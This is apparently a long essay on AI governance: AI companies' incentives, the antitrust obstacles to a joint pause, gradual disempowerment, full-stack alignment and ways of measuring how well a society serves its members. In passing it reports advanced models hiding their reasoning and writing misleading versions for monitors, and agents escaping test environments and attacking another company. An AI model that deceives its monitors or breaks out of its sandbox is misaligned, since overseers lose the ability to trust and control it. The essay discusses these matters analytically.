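The orchard had one builder, and one H who had to live with the result. With AI, the builder could be a team of engineers, the company that employs them, the state that allows the work, or humanity.

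Engineers write the code, but they don't decide whether their company keeps training more powerful models. They can object or leave. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. The company carried on without Coxon, as it probably would have without almost any other employee.

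A company is a better candidate for misalignment than humanity as a whole. Its board and officers decide what to train and can change their minds, so we can usually say what it is trying to do. States matter too, because they could forbid the work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A government that decides this is choosing to let others build AI, even if it builds none itself.

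Saying that humanity built AI it cannot align doesn't seem to identify any agent. Very few of the world's eight billion people had any part in the decision, and nobody could have made it on behalf of the rest. It is like saying that a town polluted its river when only the dye works did. Humanity isn't acting as a coherent system on AI. It is trying neither to build unaligned AI nor to prevent it, in the way that it is trying to protect the ozone layer. It makes more sense to ask why the companies are building AI that they may be unable to align, and why nobody has stopped them.

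### What the builders don't know

The simplest explanation is that AI companies want to build aligned AI and don't know how. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) describes debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Each company has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Some insiders think they will find one, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

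The builders may not know whether they have aligned their AI. More capable models are better at reward hacking, and researchers used to catch some of it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the companies didn't dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. It added that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

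Not knowing how to align an AI is a lack of ability, but that doesn't fully explain the decision to build one. Builders who are aware that they don't know how are choosing to take a risk.

If the builders lack knowledge, they should want time to acquire it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He thinks it would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a lot from models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

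### An agreement that might be illegal

An AI company that wants more time could slow down, but the usual objection is that its competitors wouldn't. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought pausing alone would mostly change which company was ahead.

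AI companies seem to be in the same position as the two lift firms that would each test every cable if the other did. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay proposing a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

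Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to restrain competition and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all the companies' paying subscribers in the United States. They object only to a company agreeing with its competitors to slow down, not to a company deciding to do so on its own.

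In June, Felstead (2026) described the legal problem with a joint pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public.

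The legal risk is greater for a pause that would work. One proposal would have companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to follow the scheme, the legal risk is low, but no one has much reason to rely on it. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make the scheme reliable, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that the companies had an agreement.

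Amodei had foreseen some of this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

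If the companies mean what they say, the law is limiting a group's ability to act on its members' shared aim. There is a good reason for that limit, because competitors' shared aim is often to charge their customers more, and the customers aren't part of the agreement. Felstead wants a narrow legal route for safety agreements and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

The legal obstacle also makes it harder to tell whether the companies are sincere. We could learn which game the lift firms were playing by offering them a binding agreement and seeing whether they signed. As long as such an agreement might be illegal, a company can promise to slow down if the others do, with little risk of having to keep its promise. Companies that badly want to slow down and companies that only want to look responsible would both make that promise.

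### What the public would accept

Builders might also go ahead because they accept risks that other people wouldn't. Several surveys with different wording are relevant here. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), asked a similar question but let people say they weren't sure. The AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), made people choose between policies and gave the strongest objection to each. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, asked about developing advanced AI.

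| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter that the pace was right, and 8% that it was too slow |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace, 2% too slowly, and 16% weren't sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | More chose required safeguards than chose either no regulation or a ban |
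| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development |

Most Americans, then, want AI to develop more slowly, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, also found that they would rather slow development than halt it. Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity, so these surveys don't show what humanity as a whole wants.

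They also don't measure how much risk people would accept. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they expect to lose their job, and not be worried about extinction. Two answers are more relevant. About eight in ten people in the Associated Press poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Future of Life Institute survey, two thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

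The heads of the AI companies say much the same about the pace of development as the majority of the public does. The public and the government differ more clearly. Only about half of the people in the Associated Press poll gave high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, which is the president's reason for not slowing down.

Builders could accept more risk than the public even if everyone had the same attitude to risk, because they have more to gain. Suppose most people have the same stakes as H in the orchard (100 now, 120 if all goes well, nothing after a disaster), so they gain on average if the chance of disaster is below one in six. Someone who owns a large part of an AI company has the same stakes except that a good result is worth 200, so the owner gains on average if the chance is below one in two. At a risk of one in four, the owner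 would go ahead and nearly everyone else would refuse.

An owner who cared about the public would notice the difference and use the public's threshold, so the difference alone doesn't show that the owner is misaligned with the public. But an owner who uses their own threshold isn't trying to do what most people want.

### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its own safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also say that in February the company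 dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signers include campaigners for a pause and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, who would give Anthropic opposite advice about what to do instead. The charges are better evidence than the number of signatures.

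The dropped commitment, for instance, fits more than one motive. A company might withdraw such a promise because a competitor was taking all the business, or because it had never wanted to keep it. Amodei defends Anthropic's general approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month. He says that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

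None of the companies is much like the saboteur in the orchard, who wanted the AI to do harm. But if something went badly wrong, Anthropic and OpenAI could not claim to be the unlucky builder either, because their leaders have warned about the danger for years.

Anthropic most resembles the gambler, who knew there was a risk and went ahead. Unlike the orchard's gambler, who told H nothing, Anthropic publishes warnings about the risk. But warning people about a risk isn't the same as asking whether they accept it, and most Americans, at least, say they want the work to go more slowly. Amodei objects to comparing AI development to a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build. He is right, and this is a reason to prefer careful builders. But a builder who reduces the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent is still imposing a 5 per cent risk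 on other people.

OpenAI is also a gambler, and it shows some signs of being a careless builder. Its agents broke out of a test in July and attacked another company. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared alongside news that they had escaped a secure environment again in September. The first escape might have been bad luck, but that's harder to say of another one two months later. But OpenAI responded by pausing training for the second time, which an indifferent builder would be less likely to do.

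The employees who told Mills they fear their executives will choose profits over safety are worried that they work for the indifferent builder. A company's statements can't settle whether they are right, but sacrifices such as delaying training or letting in outside evaluators are some evidence that it isn't indifferent. On the other side, Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion. Google and SpaceXAI are harder to place because their leaders gave up very little by publicly supporting a slowdown.

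### If we don't build it, someone worse will

Amodei's main reason for building AI is that others would build it anyway. In his view, if careful companies abstained, they would leave the technology to authoritarian governments or deprive humanity of its benefits. A careful company that takes part can publish its safety methods and press its competitors to adopt them, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

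This is a serious argument, and it can be right. Suppose that only the first company to build very powerful AI matters, that a careful company would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a careless one would have a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of being first, the risk is

½ × 5% + ½ × 20% = 12.5%.

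But another competitor may make everyone hurry. If the careful company's risk rises to 10 per cent and the careless one's to 30 per cent, the average is 20 per cent again, and joining has not reduced the risk. If the careless company copies enough of the careful one's methods to get its risk down to 10 per cent, the average falls to 7.5 per cent. So the argument depends on how the careful company affects its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

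The company making this argument isn't the best judge of it. As Felstead observes, each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep building AI. At most one can be the most careful. If four equally careful companies each overrated themselves slightly, all four would keep building, each sincerely believing it was making the world safer.

A third option is for everybody to go more slowly. H might prefer a careful builder to a careless one and still prefer to wait. The argument from less careful developers justifies building only as long as the slower option isn't available, so anyone who relies on that argument ought to be trying hard to make slowing down possible. Nate Soares, who signed the statement against Anthropic, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (writing as So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it can be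 right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than others, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

Amodei can reply that he is trying to change them. He thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, but he has proposed a law that would require independent testing of the most advanced AI and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. A law would also avoid the problem in the lawsuit. Felstead explains that if Congress required every developer to stop at certain thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors.

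If Congress drafts such a law, the companies' response will be better evidence of their aims than their essays. A company that wants to slow down, and keeps going only because of its American competitors, should support a strict bill that binds every American company. If it works to weaken the bill, it can no longer blame those competitors, though it could still cite competition from China.

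## What keeps economies, states and cultures serving people?

A law that slows AI down can only come from a government that still responds to its voters. Most governments respond at least sometimes, and most economies produce the food and houses that people want. But good intentions can't fully explain why economies and states serve people, because an economy has no aims and a state has them only on some matters.

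Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, give two explanations for why economies, states and cultures serve people. The first is explicit control, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The second is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, money or consent. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every large society has had it. They fear that AI will remove this dependence, and that people could then permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

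### An employee who needs the wage

An accountant may keep a firm's books accurately only because they need the wage, just as the greengrocer delivers oranges only for the money. Such an accountant would stop doing good work if they inherited a fortune.

An institution that is only implicitly aligned serves people in the way the accountant serves the firm, except that it may not have any motives at all. Calling it implicitly aligned is therefore a claim about its outcomes under certain conditions, not about intent alignment. An economy could serve people well for centuries and then stop, even if no aims within it had changed.

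An institution that depends on people may still not serve them if they can't withhold what it needs. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, but the plantations did not serve those workers, who couldn't leave or refuse to work without risking terrible punishment. Institutions also sometimes serve people without depending on them. Rich countries spend enormous sums on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. Pensioners vote, and younger people love some of them and expect to become pensioners themselves.

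### The economy

Firms need workers and have to pay them. The workers spend their wages, so other firms make what workers want to buy. Imagine a country with an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of firms and land. Machines then take over all the work and double the country's output. Its income is now 200, all of which goes to the owners.

A farmer in this country can grow wheat or lease the fields to a data centre. Growing wheat paid well when working households had 60 to spend on it. Now they have nothing to spend, so the farmer leases the fields. Nobody has decided to stop feeding these households, and by the usual measure the economy is doing better than ever. The households have lost both their implicit hold on the economy and their explicit control over it, since consumer choice is worth little to someone without money.

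*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, points out, however, that people will own the machines by default and so receive the income from them. Even if AI systems earned their own wages, competition from easily added AI workers might push those wages to almost nothing, and people could also tax those wages. On this view, the likely result is that a few people become extremely rich, not that humanity loses control of the economy.

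This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose economic power. That would require AI systems to own property themselves or make decisions on the owners' behalf that don't serve them. The second is easier to imagine, since many shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, but it requires AI that is at least slightly misaligned with the owners. The objection is less reassuring for the households with nothing to spend.

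### The state

A state needs taxes, and it needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out its orders. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that even a tyrant depends on some people's goodwill, because a Roman emperor could rule his subjects against their will but had to persuade his guards to follow him. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

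Some people think this explains much of what looks like human goodness. In one online discussion of whether people are aligned with each other, a commenter observed that rulers have tortured and killed millions, but that killing almost everybody they ruled would have been close to suicide, because they needed large numbers of people alive and working reasonably well. If so, the fact that no ruler has ever killed almost all of his subjects is weak evidence about rulers' motives, for the same reason that the accountant's tidy books are weak evidence of loyalty.

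AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. Automated companies could pay the taxes, drones and surveillance software could replace soldiers and police, and AI systems could do the clerks' work. A machine that obeys whoever controls it would storm a parliament if ordered to. Citizens might keep the vote but would find it harder to defend if a government decided to ignore it.

### Living on taxes and living on oil

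Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Suppose two rulers each collect 15 billion dollars a year and care only about money. Each is deciding whether to spend 2 billion a year on schools that will make workers a fifth more productive.

| | State that taxes work | State that sells oil |
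|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work | 15 billion | 1 billion |
| Revenue from oil | None | 14 billion |
| Extra revenue from more productive workers | 3 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Net gain from the schools | 1 billion | −1.8 billion |
| Loss from a month's strike by everyone outside the oilfields | 1.25 billion | 0.08 billion |

The first ruler builds the schools and the second doesn't, although neither cares about children. The first also has to listen when workers threaten to strike. The second can ignore most workers, but not those in the oil industry. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 helped bring down the Shah. If the 14 billion came from automated companies instead of oil, the sums would be the same, but there might be no workers whose strikes could threaten the ruler.

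Research on real oil states gives this reasoning some support. *What have we learned about the resource curse?* (Ross, 2014) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, increase certain kinds of corruption, and help trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The first finding is about governments that are already authoritarian, so it doesn't show that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

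Other researchers doubt that oil protects dictators at all. Countries with oil may differ from those without it in other ways, such as their history or neighbours, which could explain why they are less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. It found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

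Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that treating this long period as a whole obscures a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over their oil industries and began to receive the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil has hindered transitions to democracy since then, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. If they are right, the harm comes from the money governments receive from oil, as we would expect from the comparison of the two rulers.

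Even so, the effect isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that in Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Some scholars trace the whole pattern to particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Ross (2018) says in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that most published studies fit the idea of a curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works.

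The evidence suggests that it can be dangerous when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' work, and that strong institutions can protect against the danger. We can't tell from this evidence how far they could protect a country that no longer needed its people at all, because every oil state has needed people to run its government and defend it. Norway, for example, still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, and most Norwegian adults have jobs.

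People can also lose power without becoming poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits, and a government that grew rich from AI might do the same. But if citizens can't remove the government and it doesn't need their work, they have little power to make it keep providing those benefits.

### Culture

Culture includes languages, stories, customs and beliefs, and it has always needed people to pass it on. This limits how harmful it can be. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy, so they depended entirely on converts and adopted children for new members. They once had thousands of members and now have only a handful. A culture that kills or impoverishes everyone who adopts it will usually disappear along with them.

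The limit is loose, since cultures have kept practices like foot-binding and duelling for centuries, but it has kept most cultures within the range where people can survive, work and raise children. If AI systems write most of the stories and hold most of the conversations, an idea could spread among them even if it harmed people, without anyone intending harm. Similarly, a virus that has adapted to one species can be deadly to another, because its evolution didn't depend on whether the second species survived.

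People also control culture explicitly, by choosing what to watch, read and believe. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that this will continue as long as people have money, because AI systems will produce what people pay for. It acknowledges that some products will exploit people's weaknesses, but argues that others will see the people who fall for them doing badly and will copy those who are flourishing.

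That has happened with cigarettes, though it took decades and millions of deaths. It is less likely to work if a product changes what people count as flourishing. Someone who has come to prefer an endlessly agreeable AI companion may look at a friend's quarrelsome marriage and feel that they are doing better than the friend.

### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues think these systems would fail together, because economic power influences culture and politics, and cultural changes alter how people vote and what they buy. Suppose that automated companies come to pay most of a country's taxes. The government then has more reason to listen to them than to people who have lost their jobs, so it rejects a proposal to tax the companies more and share out the money. The companies can spend some of the money they keep on persuading people that this is fair. People who believe it vote for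 the same government again, and the companies automate further.

Economies, states and cultures normally help to correct one another. If an economy stops feeding people, they can vote for a government that will, and if a government ignores them, journalists and strikers can put pressure on it. These remedies all weaken at once if the same technology replaces workers, soldiers and journalists.

AI can also do damage where institutions still depend on people. Some institutions, like Mark's polarising social network, already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at getting those rewards.

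In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in these scenarios every change makes the next one worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, expecting to lose power to AI might lead to strikes, new political movements or violent conflict long before the loss itself. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

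This is a fair criticism, and public support for slowing AI down suggests that the reaction may already have begun. But opposition works best early. A strike can stop a factory only while the factory needs workers, so people who wait until the harm is obvious may have lost their strongest means of resisting it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that we can leave much of this problem until later, because a gradual change will give us time to understand it and powerful AI to help. But by then we might understand it very well and, for the same reason, have little influence left.

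### Would loyal AI representatives be enough?

The most common objection is that none of this could happen to people whose AI systems were intent-aligned with them. Kosoy and Christiano had made much the same objection to Critch's Production Web story. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one critic imagined everybody asking such a system what would happen under various arrangements and rejecting any that would leave them powerless. The critic didn't expect powerful people to give up control without at least asking for advice.

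*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds, much as Carl Shulman did about Critch's story, that truthful AI advisers would warn the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and that these people could reach an agreement. It therefore argues that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI seems about ten times less likely than a few people taking nearly all of it, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

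One of the paper's authors tentatively answered that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve our collective problems in our favour. The author thinks this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Clever diplomats might end an arms race, or find more elaborate ways to threaten each other. A government with weaker diplomats might also refuse a complicated deal to share power, for fear of eventually losing out under its terms.

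The author also offered an analogy in which some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. A few humans represent them faithfully, but other people in the city care only about growth and security. The representatives understand what is happening, but the monkeys can't produce wealth as the humans do, so their share of it shrinks. The city keeps offering more for the forest and raising the taxes on it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

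The analogy partly supports the critics, because the city contains powerful agents that don't serve the monkeys. But the monkeys' own representatives stay loyal throughout. A loyal representative can tell you what is coming and argue your case, but it can't make anyone need you.

Another defender of the argument described two teams of people and AI systems that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful team survives. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B give the same instruction but add that the people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win and that its people would no longer be in charge.

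The critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. If they can, team B is like Christiano's generous investor, who fell behind the others but still grew far richer. If the stronger team takes everything, as it might in a war, even a small disadvantage from staying in charge would be fatal. The critic also thought people could safely let AI make all the decisions as long as they still decided how to spend the profits.

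Kulveit himself doubts that powerful people are as free as this suggests. In the same debate, he said that prime ministers and chief executives partly serve the institutions they nominally lead, which reward them with money and status. An AI adviser might be similarly constrained. If it told a citizen that only drastic government reform could keep people in control, it might have to add that it wasn't allowed to help bring it about. A government might also keep the most capable AI for itself, since citizens could use it to organise effective protests.

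People can also want things that conflict. Someone may want to keep their influence over the future and also never think about politics. An AI that respects the second wish may leave the first unfulfilled, and it isn't obvious that this makes the AI misaligned. The critics are right that an AI that cares about what its user wants would at least mention the danger, but the user can ask it to stop.

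Loyal AI would probably prevent the worst version of gradual disempowerment, in which every human loses control. It would do less to stop a few owners and officials from ending up with nearly all the power. Even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI, only the owners' systems would have much to bargain with.

### Aligning institutions and AI together

If loyal AI isn't enough, people will have to work on institutions as well. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users, through AI systems and the companies that deploy them, up to markets and governments. David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and the one on gradual disempowerment.

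Edelman and colleagues think that information about people's values gets lost as it passes from individuals to companies to markets. A person joins a social network because they want meaningful connection. The company records this as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. Neither measure distinguishes someone who has made a friend from someone who can't stop scrolling.

They blame this partly on designers relying on preferences, which don't show why people choose as they do. Someone who puts work before family looks the same whether they are ambitious or afraid of their boss. Many AI companies instead write down principles such as "be helpful". But if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

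Edelman and colleagues prefer "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another. They compare this to grammar, which constrains how we build sentences but not what we say with them. One such model treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and doesn't see merely as a means to something else, so honesty could count but getting rich normally wouldn't.

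Researchers have tried this model on the question of how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed people about what lay behind their first answers. Some who wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion turned out to care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and looked for the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

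That is an impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk, and people may be less willing to accept losing when more is at stake, such as who should pay more tax. Judgements about pairs of values can also form a cycle, as the three households' votes on the dye works did, so someone still has to choose a rule for picking the winner.

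Of the paper's five proposed applications, three concern AI agents and two concern institutions. The agents are assistants that would help people work out what they value, moderators that would understand a community's norms (much as Hadfield recommends), and negotiators that would make commitments based on shared values.

For the economy, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that bargain with companies on behalf of many customers and pay those companies for results. Suppose a company with 1,000 users can build either of two AI assistants. The addictive one keeps 900 users but benefits only 200, while the helpful one keeps 800 and benefits 700. If the company earns 10 dollars per remaining user, it makes 9,000 dollars from the addictive assistant and 8,000 from the helpful one. If an intermediary instead pays 15 dollars for each user who benefits, the company makes 3,000 dollars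 from the addictive assistant and 10,500 from the helpful one. The company then has a reason to build the helpful assistant even if it cares only about money.

The intermediary has to know who has benefited, and the company now has a reason to make people say they benefited. Edelman and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also suggest taxing economic activity more heavily if it harms people or does not benefit them.

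For government, they propose AI representatives that can act quickly because they have a model of what their constituents value. A company's AI might otherwise get permission for a project that displaces thousands of people before any of them could object. The representatives could negotiate limits immediately and publish their reasons. Public reasons help, but a representative that infers what people would want can also overrule them while claiming to act for them, so citizens would need a way to dismiss it.

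Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their institutional proposals would mainly strengthen explicit control, by telling institutions more precisely what people want. They also warn that states and companies may invest less in people's welfare once they no longer need people to pay taxes or fight wars, and give rentier states as an example. Yet an intermediary can bargain only because its members have money that companies want, and a tax on harmful business needs a government willing to collect it. People would therefore have to set up these arrangements while they still earn wages and can withhold their work.

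## How could the alignment of a society be measured?

People can protect their influence over an economy or a state only if they notice they are losing it, and a slow loss is easy to miss. Nobody has a standard measure of how well a society serves its members, but computer scientists, political scientists and economists have measured related things: how much people's goals conflict, how often policy matches public opinion, how much people lose by acting separately, and how wrong they are about what other people want.

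### How much do people's goals conflict?

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) treat misalignment as a property of a population, which may contain people, AI systems or both. They adapted a model of public controversy that estimates how many people disagree about a topic. Their misalignment score is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the population have incompatible goals.

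In the simplest case, each member has one goal and every goal rules out all the others. If *N* is the number of members and *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers who hold each goal, then

misalignment = (the sum of 2*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ over every pair of different goals) / *N*(*N* − 1).

Suppose ten people live beside the dye works, and six want it to stay open while four want it to close. The score is 2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9), or about 0.53. If nine wanted it open and one wanted it closed, the score would be 0.2. The score is highest when opinion divides evenly. In a large population with *k* equally popular goals, the score is close to (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is a half for two goals and three quarters for four.

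Real goals often conflict only partly, and some people care more than others. The full version therefore gives each pair of goals a conflict value, *c*, between 0 and 1, and gives each member a weight, *w*, for how much the matter means to them. A pair of members then contributes

*c* × √(*w*₁ × *w*₂).

The score for one matter is the average over all pairs of members, and the overall score is the average over all matters. Because each matter is scored separately, two members can be close allies on one and opponents on another.

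Kierans and colleagues apply this to a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation software. The three have fairly compatible goals when the customer buys groceries. Late at night, however, the software's recommendations tempt the same customer into buying household goods on clearance. The customer's goal is to avoid impulse buying, the shop's is to clear its stock, and the software's is to make the bill as large as possible.

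| Pair (household goods) | Conflict | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and software | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and software | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42, compared with 0.09 for groceries, so the overall score is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues say this fits our intuitions, but that is unsurprising because they chose the conflict values and weights themselves. They leave open how anyone could learn the real values and weights.

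Kierans and colleagues' other case is a driverless car that meets a pedestrian unexpectedly. It covers eight kinds of incident, from hitting the pedestrian to blocking the road. Both parties want to avoid all eight but may disagree about how. In a simulated population of 1,000 cars and pedestrians, the score stayed low for almost any mixture of the two, even when their goals conflicted completely, because it averages all eight kinds of incident. With the weights the researchers used, an even mixture scores about 0.35 for hitting pedestrians, but only about 0.11 when the average includes the other seven kinds, which the pedestrians hardly care about.

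In an appendix, Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a snapshot, that it leaves out ways goals can help each other, and that it doesn't account for power. The last omission is the most serious for judging a society. Suppose that a dictator wants a war and all 999 of his subjects want peace. The score is 2 × 1 × 999 / (1,000 × 999), or 0.002, which is almost perfect alignment, even though the dictator could still start the war. One could count the dictator more than once, but Kierans and colleagues advise against giving some members extra weight because they want people to use the model to align AI more fairly.

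A high score isn't necessarily bad either, since people in a free country may disagree about nearly everything and settle their disagreements by voting. The score can show that members' aims conflict, but not what the group as a whole is trying to do, how able it is to do it, or how things turn out.

### Does policy match public opinion?

Political scientists can compare what people say they want with what their government does. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans between 1981 and 2002 whether they favoured particular changes in national policy. For each change, Gilens and Page had estimates of support among people on middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income. They also knew which powerful interest groups had taken sides and whether the government made the change within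 four years.

The opinions of people on middle incomes, taken alone, predicted policy quite well. But these people usually want the same things as richer people, so Gilens and Page estimated the effect of each group's opinion while holding the others fixed. A change had about an 18 per cent chance of happening when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 per cent however many people on middle incomes supported the change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

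If they are right, the American government serves its average citizens much as the greengrocer serves H. Those citizens often get what they want, but only because somebody else wants it too.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same 1,779 questions to measure how often the majority of each group got its way. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6 per cent. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The government adopted 37 per cent of the policy changes that only the rich favoured, compared with 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. Some of the changes the rich won were liberal, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

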